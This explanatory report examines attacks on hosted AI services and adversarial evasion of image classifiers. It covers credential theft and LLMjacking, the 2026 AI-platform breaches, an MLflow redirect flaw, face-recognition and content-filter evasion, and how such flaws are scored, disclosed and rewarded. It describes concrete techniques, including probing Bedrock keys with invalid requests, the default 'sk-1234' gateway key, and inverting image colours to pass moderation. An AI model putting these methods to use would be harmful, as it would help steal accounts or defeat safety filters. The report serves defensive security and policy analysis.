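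The survey probably included few people who only send pictures to a hosted classifier. Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts. They looked for people who worked directly with models or data, and did not invite those who used only tools such as ChatGPT.

### The 2026 comparison

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. They recruited the professionals at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university alumni site. The survey covered their training, their concern about attacks on models, and their experience at work. Five of the 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, five chose poisoning as the best description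 of how someone would attack one, and two chose altered inputs.

The "academia" group consisted of students interested in security, not researchers. They tried two security puzzles about machine learning and answered questions about the puzzles and their training. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacks on websites from earlier security puzzles, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. Since the industry and academia groups answered different questions, their answers do not show whether the two disagree.

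Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security, and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two about machine learning. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the two things are unrelated, and researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant. With 12 people, one different answer could move a result across that threshold. The researchers ran six tests, and a common correction for running that many lowers the threshold to about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

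### Ignorance or sensible priorities

Other surveys also suggest that many practitioners know little about these attacks. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common attacks. The survey's size is uncertain because secondhand accounts differ. Kakkad and colleagues give 72 participants, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gives 83.

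A well-informed organisation might still decide to do nothing about its model. Suppose an attack has a probability p of happening in a year and would cause a loss L, and a defence would prevent a share r of such losses. The defence is worth its yearly cost c only if

$$c<r\,p\,L$$

A hypothetical shop might face a 20% chance each year of losing $100,000 to phishing and a 2% chance of losing $50,000 to evasion. A $5,000 defence that halves the phishing risk would save $10,000 a year on average, while even a perfect defence against evasion would save only $1,000. The shop would be right to deal with phishing first and perhaps not to defend its classifier against evasion at all. A company that sells image moderation would reach a different conclusion, because people constantly try to evade its filter and its customers pay for the filter to work.

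The surveys do not show whether organisations made such a calculation. Only five of the 28 organisations in the 2020 survey had a working knowledge of the attacks, so most could hardly have estimated p or L. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts wrongly expected popular machine-learning toolkits to be secure against these attacks already. Their organisations may have ranked the risks correctly without having assessed them.

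If ignorance were the main cause, better-informed people should behave differently, but evidence on whether they do is limited. Kakkad and colleagues found more concern among people with security training, but concern need not lead to spending. Grosse and colleagues found that knowledge of AI security did not affect how much access organisations gave to their models and data. Informed people may consider the risk acceptable, or someone else in the company may decide who gets access.

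Hosted services also raise the question of who is responsible for robustness. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A customer who relies on the provider in this way may never test the service with an altered picture, and the provider cannot test the threshold, review rules and upload software that the customer has added.

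## Recorded attacks on hosted AI services

Incident reports are the main evidence of what criminals have done to hosted AI services, and they cover only attacks that someone noticed and disclosed.

The best-documented attacks on hosted AI between 2024 and 2026 were thefts of keys, data and computing power. Most involved language models, smaller platforms or software customers ran themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about the image classifiers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They show that attackers want access to AI accounts, and how they get it. They don't show how often anyone breaks into a service like SafeSearch. Records of people fooling classifiers are fewer and less detailed.

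### Running up someone else's bill

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, May 2024) describes attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach language models at the account owner's expense. Brucato's employer, the security company Sysdig, coined the term. The attackers took the credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They had a script that tested credentials on ten AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, which is AWS's service for language models, and services from Microsoft and Google.

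The attackers tested credentials on Bedrock at almost no cost by requesting a reply with a maximum length of −1, which always fails, and reading the error message. An error about the length meant that the credentials worked and the owner had enabled the model. An access-denied error meant that the credentials could not be used for that model. The attackers also checked whether the account kept copies of prompts and replies.

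They apparently planned to sell the access. Their script referred to a program that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials. Brucato estimated the most this could cost a victim, assuming 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) a minute in each of four regions, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

$$500\times\$0.016\times 60\times 24\times 4=\$46{,}080\text{ per day}$$

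That figure was a worst-case estimate, but victims have since received larger bills. Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports that requests to language models rose tenfold during July 2024 in the activity Sysdig could see. The AI Incident Database adds that attackers had reportedly begun to switch on models the owner had never enabled and to delete logging settings. Some buyers of stolen access apparently wanted to evade sanctions. Morin's *LLMjacking* (February 2026) describes a marketplace that sold stolen access through Telegram and Discord, so buyers no longer needed technical skill.

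### The incidents of October 2026

At the end of October 2026, *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine companies that had disclosed security incidents that month. The companies provide tools and computers for building and running AI applications. Read and McCarthy, who work for the cloud-security company Wiz, soon added Brev (owned by the chip maker NVIDIA), Trigger.dev and Chainstack. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) includes another company, WorkOS.

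Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI said attackers got in with stolen credentials, Warp suspected they came through an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the attacks, but the public reports all described intruders searching for stored keys, especially keys to AI services. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach.

Railway, which hosts applications for developers, published one of the fuller accounts. According to its *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the company prepared different customers' programs on the same virtual machines. On 20 October, a criminal used an unknown flaw to get partly past the barrier between them. Researchers had demonstrated failures of tenant isolation before, but in test accounts.

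The attacker found a credential on the shared machine. Railway had meant it only for preparing programs, but another internal system also accepted it, which eventually gave the attacker a copy of Railway's code. The attacker used the code to find further weaknesses and decrypted stored settings from at most about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. An alert about unusual requests reached an engineer six and a half hours after the break-in, and Railway did not get the attacker out until the next morning.

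An attacker who breached the cloud hosting firm Railway stole AI keys, which led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Railway believes the attacker wanted to sell the keys to people who train new models on the answers of existing ones. The company promised to pay whatever the AI providers did not refund.

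Read and McCarthy also traced what happened to a Bedrock key stolen in one of the October breaches. Someone tested it with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft, and a small program then checked every day that it still worked. Four days after the first test, the thief found out which models the key could reach, then made about 800,000 requests in thirty hours, or more than seven a second. Roughly 90% of them succeeded. They report no flaw in Bedrock itself, which was answering requests made with a valid key.

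One of the October breaches did involve classification. Greig reports that the workplace-software company Notion used Fireworks to classify data about how its customers used AI. Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice that month and took billing records, secrets and datasets. In November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data, and Notion switched the feature off. Greig does not mention any wrong labels. The danger was to the data Notion had sent for labelling, and customers of any hosted classifier face a similar risk.

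### Gateways and MLflow

A company that uses several language models often sends its requests through a gateway, a program that holds the keys for each provider and decides where each request goes. An intruder who takes over the gateway may get all the keys at once. Microsoft's study *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes three intrusions, each into a different program. Only one of these programs, LiteLLM, is a gateway.

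| Program | What it does | What the attackers were after |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to model providers | Keys, database records, lasting access, and computing power to mine cryptocurrency |
| RAGFlow | Lets language models draw on a company's documents | Keys that users entered after the break-in |
| Kestra | Runs automated tasks | Secrets, other data, and computing power for mining |

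In the RAGFlow case, the attackers altered the program to send them a copy of each new key as a user saved it. Microsoft picked these cases from its own investigations and does not say how many others it had, so they illustrate what attackers want but do not show how common such intrusions are.

Some intruders used AI servers for purposes unrelated to AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a LiteLLM server mining cryptocurrency in June 2026. The server had permission to use Bedrock, and the intruder could presumably have resold that access, but the abuse that Darktrace described would have worked on any rented computer.

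Other attackers clearly knew AI software well. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what visitors did to decoy servers that Wiz ran for 90 days. Some read LiteLLM's administrator key directly from the running program's memory. Others logged in with "sk-1234", the example key in LiteLLM's setup guide, and asked which model was answering. In February 2026, Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet accepted the example key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). The owners of 191 of those 294 gateways had set no key, so any key would have worked.

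*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tampered release from October that stole credentials. Even a well-configured gateway was at risk if its owner installed it.

The MLflow attackers also sought cloud credentials. MLflow is a free program for managing and deploying machine-learning models. Its default server let anyone, without logging in, make it send a test message to a web address and report the reply. According to the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the server checked the original address but not any address it was redirected to. An attacker could therefore supply an address that passed the check but redirected to the cloud's metadata service, an internal service that can give programs on a machine their temporary credentials. MLflow would then show the attacker the service's reply.

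The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, has a severity score of 9.3. Attackers began using it to steal credentials and secrets within hours after it was assigned a CVE, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. Customers who ran their own MLflow servers had to install the fix themselves. Hosted classifiers that fetch images from web addresses, as Google's does, need protection against the same technique, but these attacks are not evidence that any of them has been exploited this way.

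### Classifiers that people have fooled

Some of the best-known evasion cases in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue are exercises, including a 2019 demonstration in which researchers got malware past a detector made by the company Cylance. Two of the real incidents in the catalogue involve identity checks.

In 2018, two people in China began getting past the face-recognition check of a local tax system. According to ATLAS, they bought photographs of other people's faces, turned them into moving videos, and modified phones to send the system these videos instead of the camera's picture. They then issued fake invoices through a shell company. They collected $77 million according to ATLAS, but a 2021 South China Morning Post report gives about the same sum as the value of the invoices, which may not be what the two earned. The fraud worked because the recognition system accepted an animated photograph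 as a live person, and the software treated the video sent by the phone as real camera footage.

The second incident involved ID.me, a US company that verifies identities online for government agencies. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, according to ATLAS. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details, then wore the same wig for the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. He withdrew at least $3.4 million, and a federal court later sent him to prison. The face comparison correctly matched two pictures of the same man, but the check on the licence failed to detect the forgery.

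A case from Hong Kong is a clearer example of a fooled face-recognition model. In February 2024, CNN reported that, according to police, fraudsters had used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. They had used deepfakes to get past face recognition on at least 20 occasions. A deepfake is meant to look like the person on the card, and the police did not describe anyone calculating which pixels to change to mislead a particular model.

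People have used trial and error on a large scale to get past content filters. After a gunman livestreamed the March 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 (20%) got past the filter at first. Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions and said some people were editing the video to defeat its detection. Others had simply filmed a screen. Facebook's system relied heavily on matching uploads to known copies, which is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar video is violent.

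None of these accounts describes an attacker using a model's gradient or hundreds of queries to alter an input, and none names an Amazon, Google or Microsoft classification service as the system that failed. The cases fit the claim that real attackers prefer simple methods, as do the stretched logos that Apruzzese and colleagues found on phishing pages. However, the cases include only attacks that came to light, so they may not be representative.

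### Why stolen accounts dominate the record

When a thief uses someone else's AI account, the owner is billed for it, so Morin advises security staff to treat unexpected spending as a possible sign of a break-in. Attacks also become known when breached companies tell their customers and journalists report the breaches.

Evasion often leaves no clear record of an attack. If a seller gets a gory poster past SafeSearch, the marketplace's records contain a normal request, a valid token and a rating of "unlikely". A moderator who later notices the poster will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues showed that such mistakes also happen without an attack. The identity frauds in China and California came to light because money had gone to the wrong people and the authorities investigated.

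This difference can distort the record enormously. Let T and E be the true numbers of account thefts and evasions, and let a and b be the chances that one of each becomes public. On average,

$$\frac{\text{recorded thefts}}{\text{recorded evasions}}\approx\frac{T}{E}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

If one theft in ten became public but only one evasion in 100,000, the record would contain 10,000 thefts for every evasion even if the two were equally common. These rates are hypothetical, and none of these sources measures the real ones, so the small number of recorded evasions is very weak evidence of how many occur.

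The imbalance is also partly due to who writes the reports. Sysdig and Wiz sell software that monitors cloud accounts, so they are well placed to notice a strange login but not a wrong label from a model. Careless and greedy attackers are probably overrepresented among the recorded evasions, because someone who files 180 false claims is much more likely to get caught than someone who posts one altered picture.

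### What it would take to count evasions

An auditor estimating how often evasion occurs needs the images that a filter accepted, and ordinary logs may not contain them. Brucato notes that CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, shows that someone called a Bedrock model but omits the prompt and the reply. The account's owner must turn on separate logging to keep those, and choose a storage location for images. An audit of a classifier would need the image as the model received it, the full answer, the model version, the account, and what the customer's application did next.

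Reviewers could then check a random sample of accepted images, but the sample would have to be large. If one accepted image in 10,000 is a deliberate evasion, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need about 30,000 images, which would take one person around 42 hours at five seconds each.

They could save time by looking harder where evasion is more likely, for example at accounts whose earlier uploads the filter had rejected. They would then have to correct for the uneven sampling by counting each evasion found as 1/π evasions, where π is the chance that they would have checked that image. Say they check every image from the suspicious accounts and find 12 evasions, then check 1% of everything else and find 2. The estimate is

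$$12+\frac{2}{0.01}=212$$

Most of that total is based on two images, so the true number could be from about 36 to 730, using the usual 95% confidence interval for such small counts.

Reviewers would also have to separate deliberate evasions from honest mistakes. Inverted colours are easy to recognise. A series of rejected versions followed by an accepted one suggests trial and error, while hundreds of nearly identical queries suggest an automated search. An image computed on a surrogate model may leave neither pattern, because the attacker develops it outside the service. An auditor could compress or slightly blur the image to see whether the correct label returns, but some computed alterations survive compression, and borderline images can change label without any attack.

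The evidence may also be split between two companies. If a seller practises on a private Google account, Google has the trial images and the marketplace has only the successful one. Neither company could reconstruct the attack without the other's records.

Keeping those records is also risky because they would contain people's faces, private photographs and illegal material. Attackers stole customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms for months, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such firms, responded by removing 125 connections from the group it treats as keeping no customer data. Customers who insist that a provider keep nothing protect themselves against this kind of theft, but they also make a later audit impossible. As a compromise, a provider could store a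 small random sample of full images for a short time, and only fingerprints of the rest. The fingerprints would still reveal runs of nearly identical queries, but a reviewer could not use them to tell whether a label was wrong.

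## How model flaws are reported, scored and rewarded

When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the next steps are well established. The researcher reports it to the company that makes the product, the company writes a fix, and the flaw gets a CVE identifier so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Customers then check which of their systems run the affected version and install the fix.

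Much of this process depends on whether a flaw has a CVE identifier. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have one. When a federal rule requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanning tools also tend to match software versions against lists of CVEs.

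The process for reporting, scoring and rewarding flaws is designed for cases with a product, a defect and a fix. The leaking image decoder fits this pattern, but the dotted poster that got past SafeSearch does not, because there is a product but no defect or fix. Customers also can't check whether a model still makes the same mistake after Google updates it.

A flaw in a model can count as a vulnerability under the broad definition used by Spring and colleagues, which covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. It doesn't require a programming mistake. The difficulties come later, when someone has to name the flaw, score it, fix it and decide whom to tell.

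### CERT/CC's note on misclassification

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies deal with vulnerabilities, tried to fit evasion into this process. In note VU#425163, it warned that an attacker who can influence the input can force a label of their choice from any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm", meaning that the warning applies to every network trained this way and not to one company's product.

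The note's formal definition restates the evasion problem but describes ε, the limit on the change to the image, only as "some arbitrary" value, which is too loose. If ε could be arbitrarily small, the claim would be false for most images, because a network normally gives the same label to every image close enough to the original. The attack works only if ε is larger than the distance from the original image to the decision boundary.

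The note's examples are a speech recogniser that transcribes a clip wrongly, a face recogniser fooled by spectacle frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on a closed test road. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

CERT/CC did not notify any vendors because its advice was generic. It knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended putting several layers of protection around the model and using adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but is not guaranteed to stop them. It also warned that merely cleaning up the input or hiding the gradient will not stop an attacker who knows about the defence.

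CERT/CC evidently never scored the flaw, so the note's web page displays a default CVSS score of 0, which is easy to misread as "harmless". A CVSS score is calculated from answers to a fixed set of questions, which analysts record in a string called a vector. In this note's vector, every answer that affects the basic score is a dash. Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the note, scored the flaw as an experiment and got 10.0, the maximum.

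### Two scores for one Azure flaw

Microsoft gave the Azure AI Face flaw, which could let an attacker fool an authentication check, a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.9. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored it 8.8 because it rated a single metric differently. GCVE reproduces both vectors.

| Field | What it asks | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Same |
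| Attack complexity | How hard is the attack to carry out? | Low | Same |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | Low | Same |
| User interaction | Must someone else do something? | No | Same |
| Scope | Can the damage reach beyond the vulnerable part? | Yes ("changed") | No ("unchanged") |
| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High | Same |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | Same |
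| Availability | How much can the attacker disrupt? | High | Same |

CVSS converts the answers into one number for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does. With scope unchanged, it adds the two. With scope changed, it calculates both slightly differently and multiplies the total by 1.08. It then rounds up to the next tenth:

$$\text{unchanged: } 2.835+5.873=8.708\;\rightarrow\;8.8$$

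$$\text{changed: } 1.08\times(3.110+6.048)=9.89\;\rightarrow\;9.9$$

The difference moves the flaw from "high" to "critical", which starts at 9.0. Microsoft's answer implies that an intruder could have used the Face service to affect something outside it. That answer is probably better informed, because Microsoft knows how its services connect, while NIST's analysts presumably had little more than a one-sentence public description. The record doesn't include either party's reasons.

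### Scoring an altered picture

The same form is much harder to fill in for the dotted poster, although some answers are straightforward. A seller can upload the picture from anywhere without help, and reads no private data and interrupts no service. The privileges required are low because the seller needs an ordinary marketplace account, or "none" if the site accepts anonymous uploads.

The other fields are open to argument:

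- **Attack complexity** is low if one pattern of dots works on almost any picture, and high if the seller has to work out a new pattern each time.
- **Integrity** depends on what the customer does with the rating. The seller has altered no stored data, but has corrupted an answer that the customer may rely on.
- **Scope** depends on where one draws the line. SafeSearch and the marketplace belong to different companies, which suggests "changed". An analyst who treats SafeSearch as one part of the marketplace's own system would choose "unchanged".

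The table gives the scores for three invented customers, assuming low complexity. All three use the same model, and the attacker uses the same dots.

| What the customer uses the rating for | Integrity | Score, scope unchanged | Score, scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cover pictures for private albums | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blocking gory listings, which staff also check | Low | 4.3 | 5.0 |
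| Deciding what children see, with no other check | High | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Changing the attack complexity to "high" would lower the score from 4.3 to 3.1. The flaw might then not get a CVE, since Amazon issues them only for scores of 4.0 or more.

Neither Google nor a researcher testing SafeSearch from a private account knows how every customer uses it. Under CVSS, analysts should assume the reasonable worst case, but a general-purpose classifier has so many possible uses that someone can nearly always imagine a terrible one. Spring and colleagues reached a score of 10.0 this way, taking as their worst case the Tesla, where a wrong answer could cause a crash.

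They thought the result was out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities and suspected a problem with CVSS, which people who work on medical devices and industrial control systems have also criticised. They preferred a method in which each organisation sets priorities according to its own circumstances. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now adds assessments of this type to CVE records. For the Azure AI Face flaw, it recorded no exploitation, an attack that could not easily be automated, and a "total" technical impact. A customer still has to add how much it depends on the product.

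### A CVE or a category

Spring and colleagues also checked whether VU#425163 qualified for a CVE under the 2020 assignment rules. Under those rules, a flaw must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, should count if it violates the product's security policy, and may count if it has a negative impact. The first test was of little use because nobody owns gradient descent, but the other two supported a CVE. Another rule assigns a single CVE when there is no secure way to use a technique, so one identifier would have covered nearly every neural network.

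They concluded that, strictly under the rules, the flaw deserved a CVE, but several of them and several CERT/CC analysts disliked the idea. They objected that the flaw had no owner and that many models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also have policies that require them to fix anything with a CVE promptly, and nobody could fix this one.

They also examined the alternative of giving CVEs to individual trained models. Their example was a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two public models for detecting people. Advice about a specific model can be more concrete. An operator might switch to infrared cameras, because a shirt that produces a misleading heat pattern is harder to make. But every released model would have open CVEs, most of them probably rated critical, and researchers might stop sharing models if they saw a CVE as a black mark.

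The objection about ownership hardly applies to hosted classifiers. Google owns SafeSearch and can change it, and Microsoft already issues CVEs for services that customers never install. The lack of a complete fix is still a problem, and so is the short life of a hosted model, because a CVE could describe a version that the provider silently replaced a month later.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of weakness instead of individual flaws, does have a category for such flaws. CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning or another automated method to recognise things and do not properly handle inputs altered to mislead that method. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* shows three CVEs filed under CWE-1039.

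| Product | What an attacker could do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Several Cisco products (2023) | Get harmful network traffic past an inspection program | 5.8 |
| Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system (2025) | Deceive the recognition system while at the computer | 5.1 |
| AiDex, an application with a chatbot (2025) | List other users' credentials by sending messages to the chatbot | 9.3 |

Of these, only the Windows Hello flaw clearly resembles evasion of a recognition model. Cisco traced its flaw to a module that inspects file transfers, and the AiDex attack misused a language model. The AiDex score also uses a newer version of CVSS, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Because the category mixes different kinds of flaws, its total number of entries isn't a reliable count of evasion flaws.

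The Windows Hello case still matters because Microsoft assigned a CVE to a flaw it described as poor handling of adversarial inputs, and listed the Windows versions that fixed it. Spring and colleagues mention an earlier case, CVE-2019-8760, which Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models in Face ID. In both cases, the recogniser controlled access to a device and the vendor could send out an update. Neither update shows that the recogniser will resist new adversarial inputs.

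The advice attached to CWE-1039 also conflicts with CERT/CC's by listing input transformations as a defence. CERT/CC had warned that this kind of defence would fail against an informed attacker, so a provider that adopted only input transformations could easily overestimate its protection. Both sets of advice recommend adversarial training, and CWE-1039's also suggests combining several models and calling in a person when the model's output is unusually uncertain.

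### Security flaw or quality limitation

One argument for treating evasion as a security flaw is that it defeats the purpose for which customers buy the service. A marketplace pays for moderation largely to stop people from posting forbidden pictures. If people can get past the filter whenever they like, it has failed at that job, even if no one has broken into a server.

An ordinary error rate doesn't measure how well a service handles inputs altered to evade it. In the 2026 audit, Amazon's moderation service missed about 4% of the unaltered pornographic images, but would have missed nearly half with inverted colours. A customer who planned for the 4% rate would badly underestimate how much a determined uploader could get through. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could itself serve as a security policy, which an attacker violates by sending inputs that would otherwise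 be rare.

On the other side, nobody promised a 4% error rate on inverted pictures. Every known image classifier makes mistakes that someone can find, so customers learn very little from a notice that one more can be fooled. Many wrong labels also do no harm. If an alert stays open for years, security staff may learn to ignore alerts. The people who train the model can deal with the problem better than an emergency response team, and they need measurements on thousands of pictures rather than one striking example.

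Security staff already track weaknesses that nobody can repair, so the lack of a fix is not decisive. MD5, an old method of computing digital fingerprints, has a CVE because attackers can create two files with the same fingerprint. Engineers could replace MD5 with something safer, but today's image classifiers have no equally practical replacement. The comparison is therefore a better argument for warning people about evasion than for demanding a patch.

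The most workable rule is to treat a wrong label as a security flaw if an attacker can reliably use it to do something the customer installed the classifier to prevent, and as a quality problem otherwise. The same error can then be a security flaw on a children's site and a quality problem in a photo album, which is awkward for a system that gives each flaw one identifier and one score. Providers could help by publishing error rates for common image alterations such as noise, blur and inverted colours. Researchers could then show that a service does worse than its published rates, and customers could decide whether those rates are good enough.

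### Whom to tell, and when

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, a researcher tells the vendor first and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Spring and colleagues observed that researchers who attack machine learning generally publish without warning the vendor, and predicted that the two practices would conflict.

In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue that disclosure has to change because vendors often cannot offer a good fix. They describe a competition to make image classifiers more robust, in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. It required additional training on more than a billion images, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Cost can rule out even a partial fix. OpenAI found a bug that affected its language model GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify spending an estimated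 $4.6 million on retraining.

If a vendor can't fix a flaw, telling only the vendor leaves customers taking a risk they don't know about. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want researchers to also tell users, and to suggest ways of limiting the damage, such as a second, independent sensor. They criticise a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is vulnerable by design, because the same reasoning could leave users of most machine-learning systems unaware of flaws.

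Lohn and Hoffman also recommend that disclosures include working attacks, because customers cannot scan a model for flaws as they would scan ordinary software. They considered this less risky than publishing software attacks, since attacks on machine learning often fail outside the laboratory. That reasoning now applies less well to hosted classifiers, because anyone can invert the colours of a picture, and the label-only attack published in 2026 worked on live services. Their point that a flaw may affect only one user's model also applies poorly to these services, since many customers share the same model.

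Liu and colleagues, who developed the label-only attack, wrote that standard coordinated disclosure was "less applicable" because they had demonstrated a general weakness of neural networks rather than a bug in one company's software. They said they were notifying the security teams of Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga upon the paper's acceptance, and they released their code publicly. They acknowledged that the code could help people get past content filters, but judged that exposing the weakness would do more good by encouraging stronger defences.

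The researchers were right that there was no patch to wait for, but that is a weaker reason not to give early notice. A provider could use the time to look for the attack's characteristic patterns in its traffic, test a partial defence, or warn customers who rely on the classifier alone. A delay of a few weeks would have been a minor inconvenience for the researchers.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors have clarified their policies to cover AI since an earlier study of disclosure rules. It also explains that AI flaws often exploit systems that behave probabilistically, which makes the flaws harder to classify, report and repair.

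A report on evasion needs more than one successful example. It should give the provider the original images, how they were altered, the rule for interpreting the service's output, the success rate and the dates of the tests. Without the dates, the provider's engineers may try to reproduce the result on a different model.

### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon accept

Microsoft has the most detailed rules. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote its early guide to sorting reports about machine learning. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems and said outside researchers could use it too. The classification includes evasion, which Microsoft calls "input perturbation", and gives the example of an altered image that a classifier mislabels.

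As of late 2024, Microsoft rated the severity of an evasion flaw as "critical" if it let an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user without the victim doing anything, and "important" if the victim had to act, for example by clicking a link. If the attacker could only influence the model's output, Microsoft called the flaw a "content-related issue" and assessed it separately under its principles for responsible AI. An image that gets past a moderation filter would normally fall into this category, regardless of how many people then saw it.

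Microsoft rated the theft of a confidential model "critical", even when the attacker used only the model's answers, but rated membership inference "moderate" at most. Both ratings apply only if the attacker's result is accurate enough. Microsoft's example of theft is a copy that works the same way as the original, so a rough copy, like the one researchers made of Microsoft's emotion classifier, might not qualify as critical.

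Google's rule on evasion came closest to depending on what the classifier protects. Criteria published in October 2023 (Google, 2023) put an altered input in scope if an attacker could reliably cause a wrong label in a security control and gain something from it, and out of scope if the wrong label led to no convincing attack. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* used the same wording. A report about the dotted poster might have qualified if Google accepted that a marketplace's moderation filter was a security control.

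In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that it covers flaws in which interacting with a language model or other generative AI is essential. Qualifying problems include theft of sensitive data, theft of models, and harmful actions by an AI system. Sending a dotted picture to an ordinary image classifier does not obviously qualify.

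Under the rules in force in March 2025, Google's cloud programme was an uncertain alternative. The *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered design problems that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, but a seller who fools SafeSearch with their own picture does not affect anyone else's data. The rewards clearly favoured service-level flaws. Google offered up to $101,010 for breaking into its production systems and at most $3,133.70 for excessive default permissions, the kind of problem Unit 42 found on Vertex AI. Reports that included a fix and an explanation of the cause earned 50% more, but an outsider would find it hard to provide these for a model whose parameters are secret.

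Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has no special rule for evasion. Its *Vulnerability Reporting* sets three conditions for a CVE. The flaw must affect a product available to customers, it must score at least 4.0, and customers must need to act or assess the impact, unless the flaw is likely to become public anyway. An evasion flaw could meet the last condition, since customers might want to change their thresholds. Under a 2025 version of the policy on the reporting platform HackerOne, AWS rejects most reports about rate limiting, so it would probably reject a report that an attacker can send thousands of queries.

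AWS pays nothing for reports through its public programme, but researchers who take part can earn an invitation to a private one that pays, according to The Stack. Amazon runs a separate public programme that pays, but it excludes AWS services, including Rekognition. CyberScoop reports that Amazon has paid more than $55,000 for 30 AI-related flaws through its broader public programme, or roughly $1,800 each.

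| | Evasion of a classifier | When a hosted service gets a CVE | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Security flaw if it exposes another user's data or lets the attacker act as that user; otherwise a content issue | Critical flaws, even if customers need to do nothing | Not set by the severity classification |
| Google | In scope under the 2023 criteria if it reliably defeats a security control | Critical flaws | Up to $101,010 for cloud flaws and $30,000 for generative AI |
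| AWS | No specific rule | Score of 4.0 or more, plus the other two conditions | None in the public programme |

These rules give researchers little financial reason to report evasion. Breaking tenant isolation may earn a researcher tens of thousands of dollars, while finding a reliable way past an image filter may earn nothing and lead to a published paper instead. The low number of CVEs for hosted classifiers is therefore partly a result of the rules and is weak evidence of how robust the models are.

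### Terms of service and protection for researchers

Testing a live service can also breach the contract a researcher accepted when opening an account. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have violated standard terms on reverse engineering or automated testing, but they considered a limited violation necessary to learn how real services behave. To limit the harm, they used properly registered accounts, paid the fees, kept their request rate low, and did not try to copy the models or break into the underlying systems.

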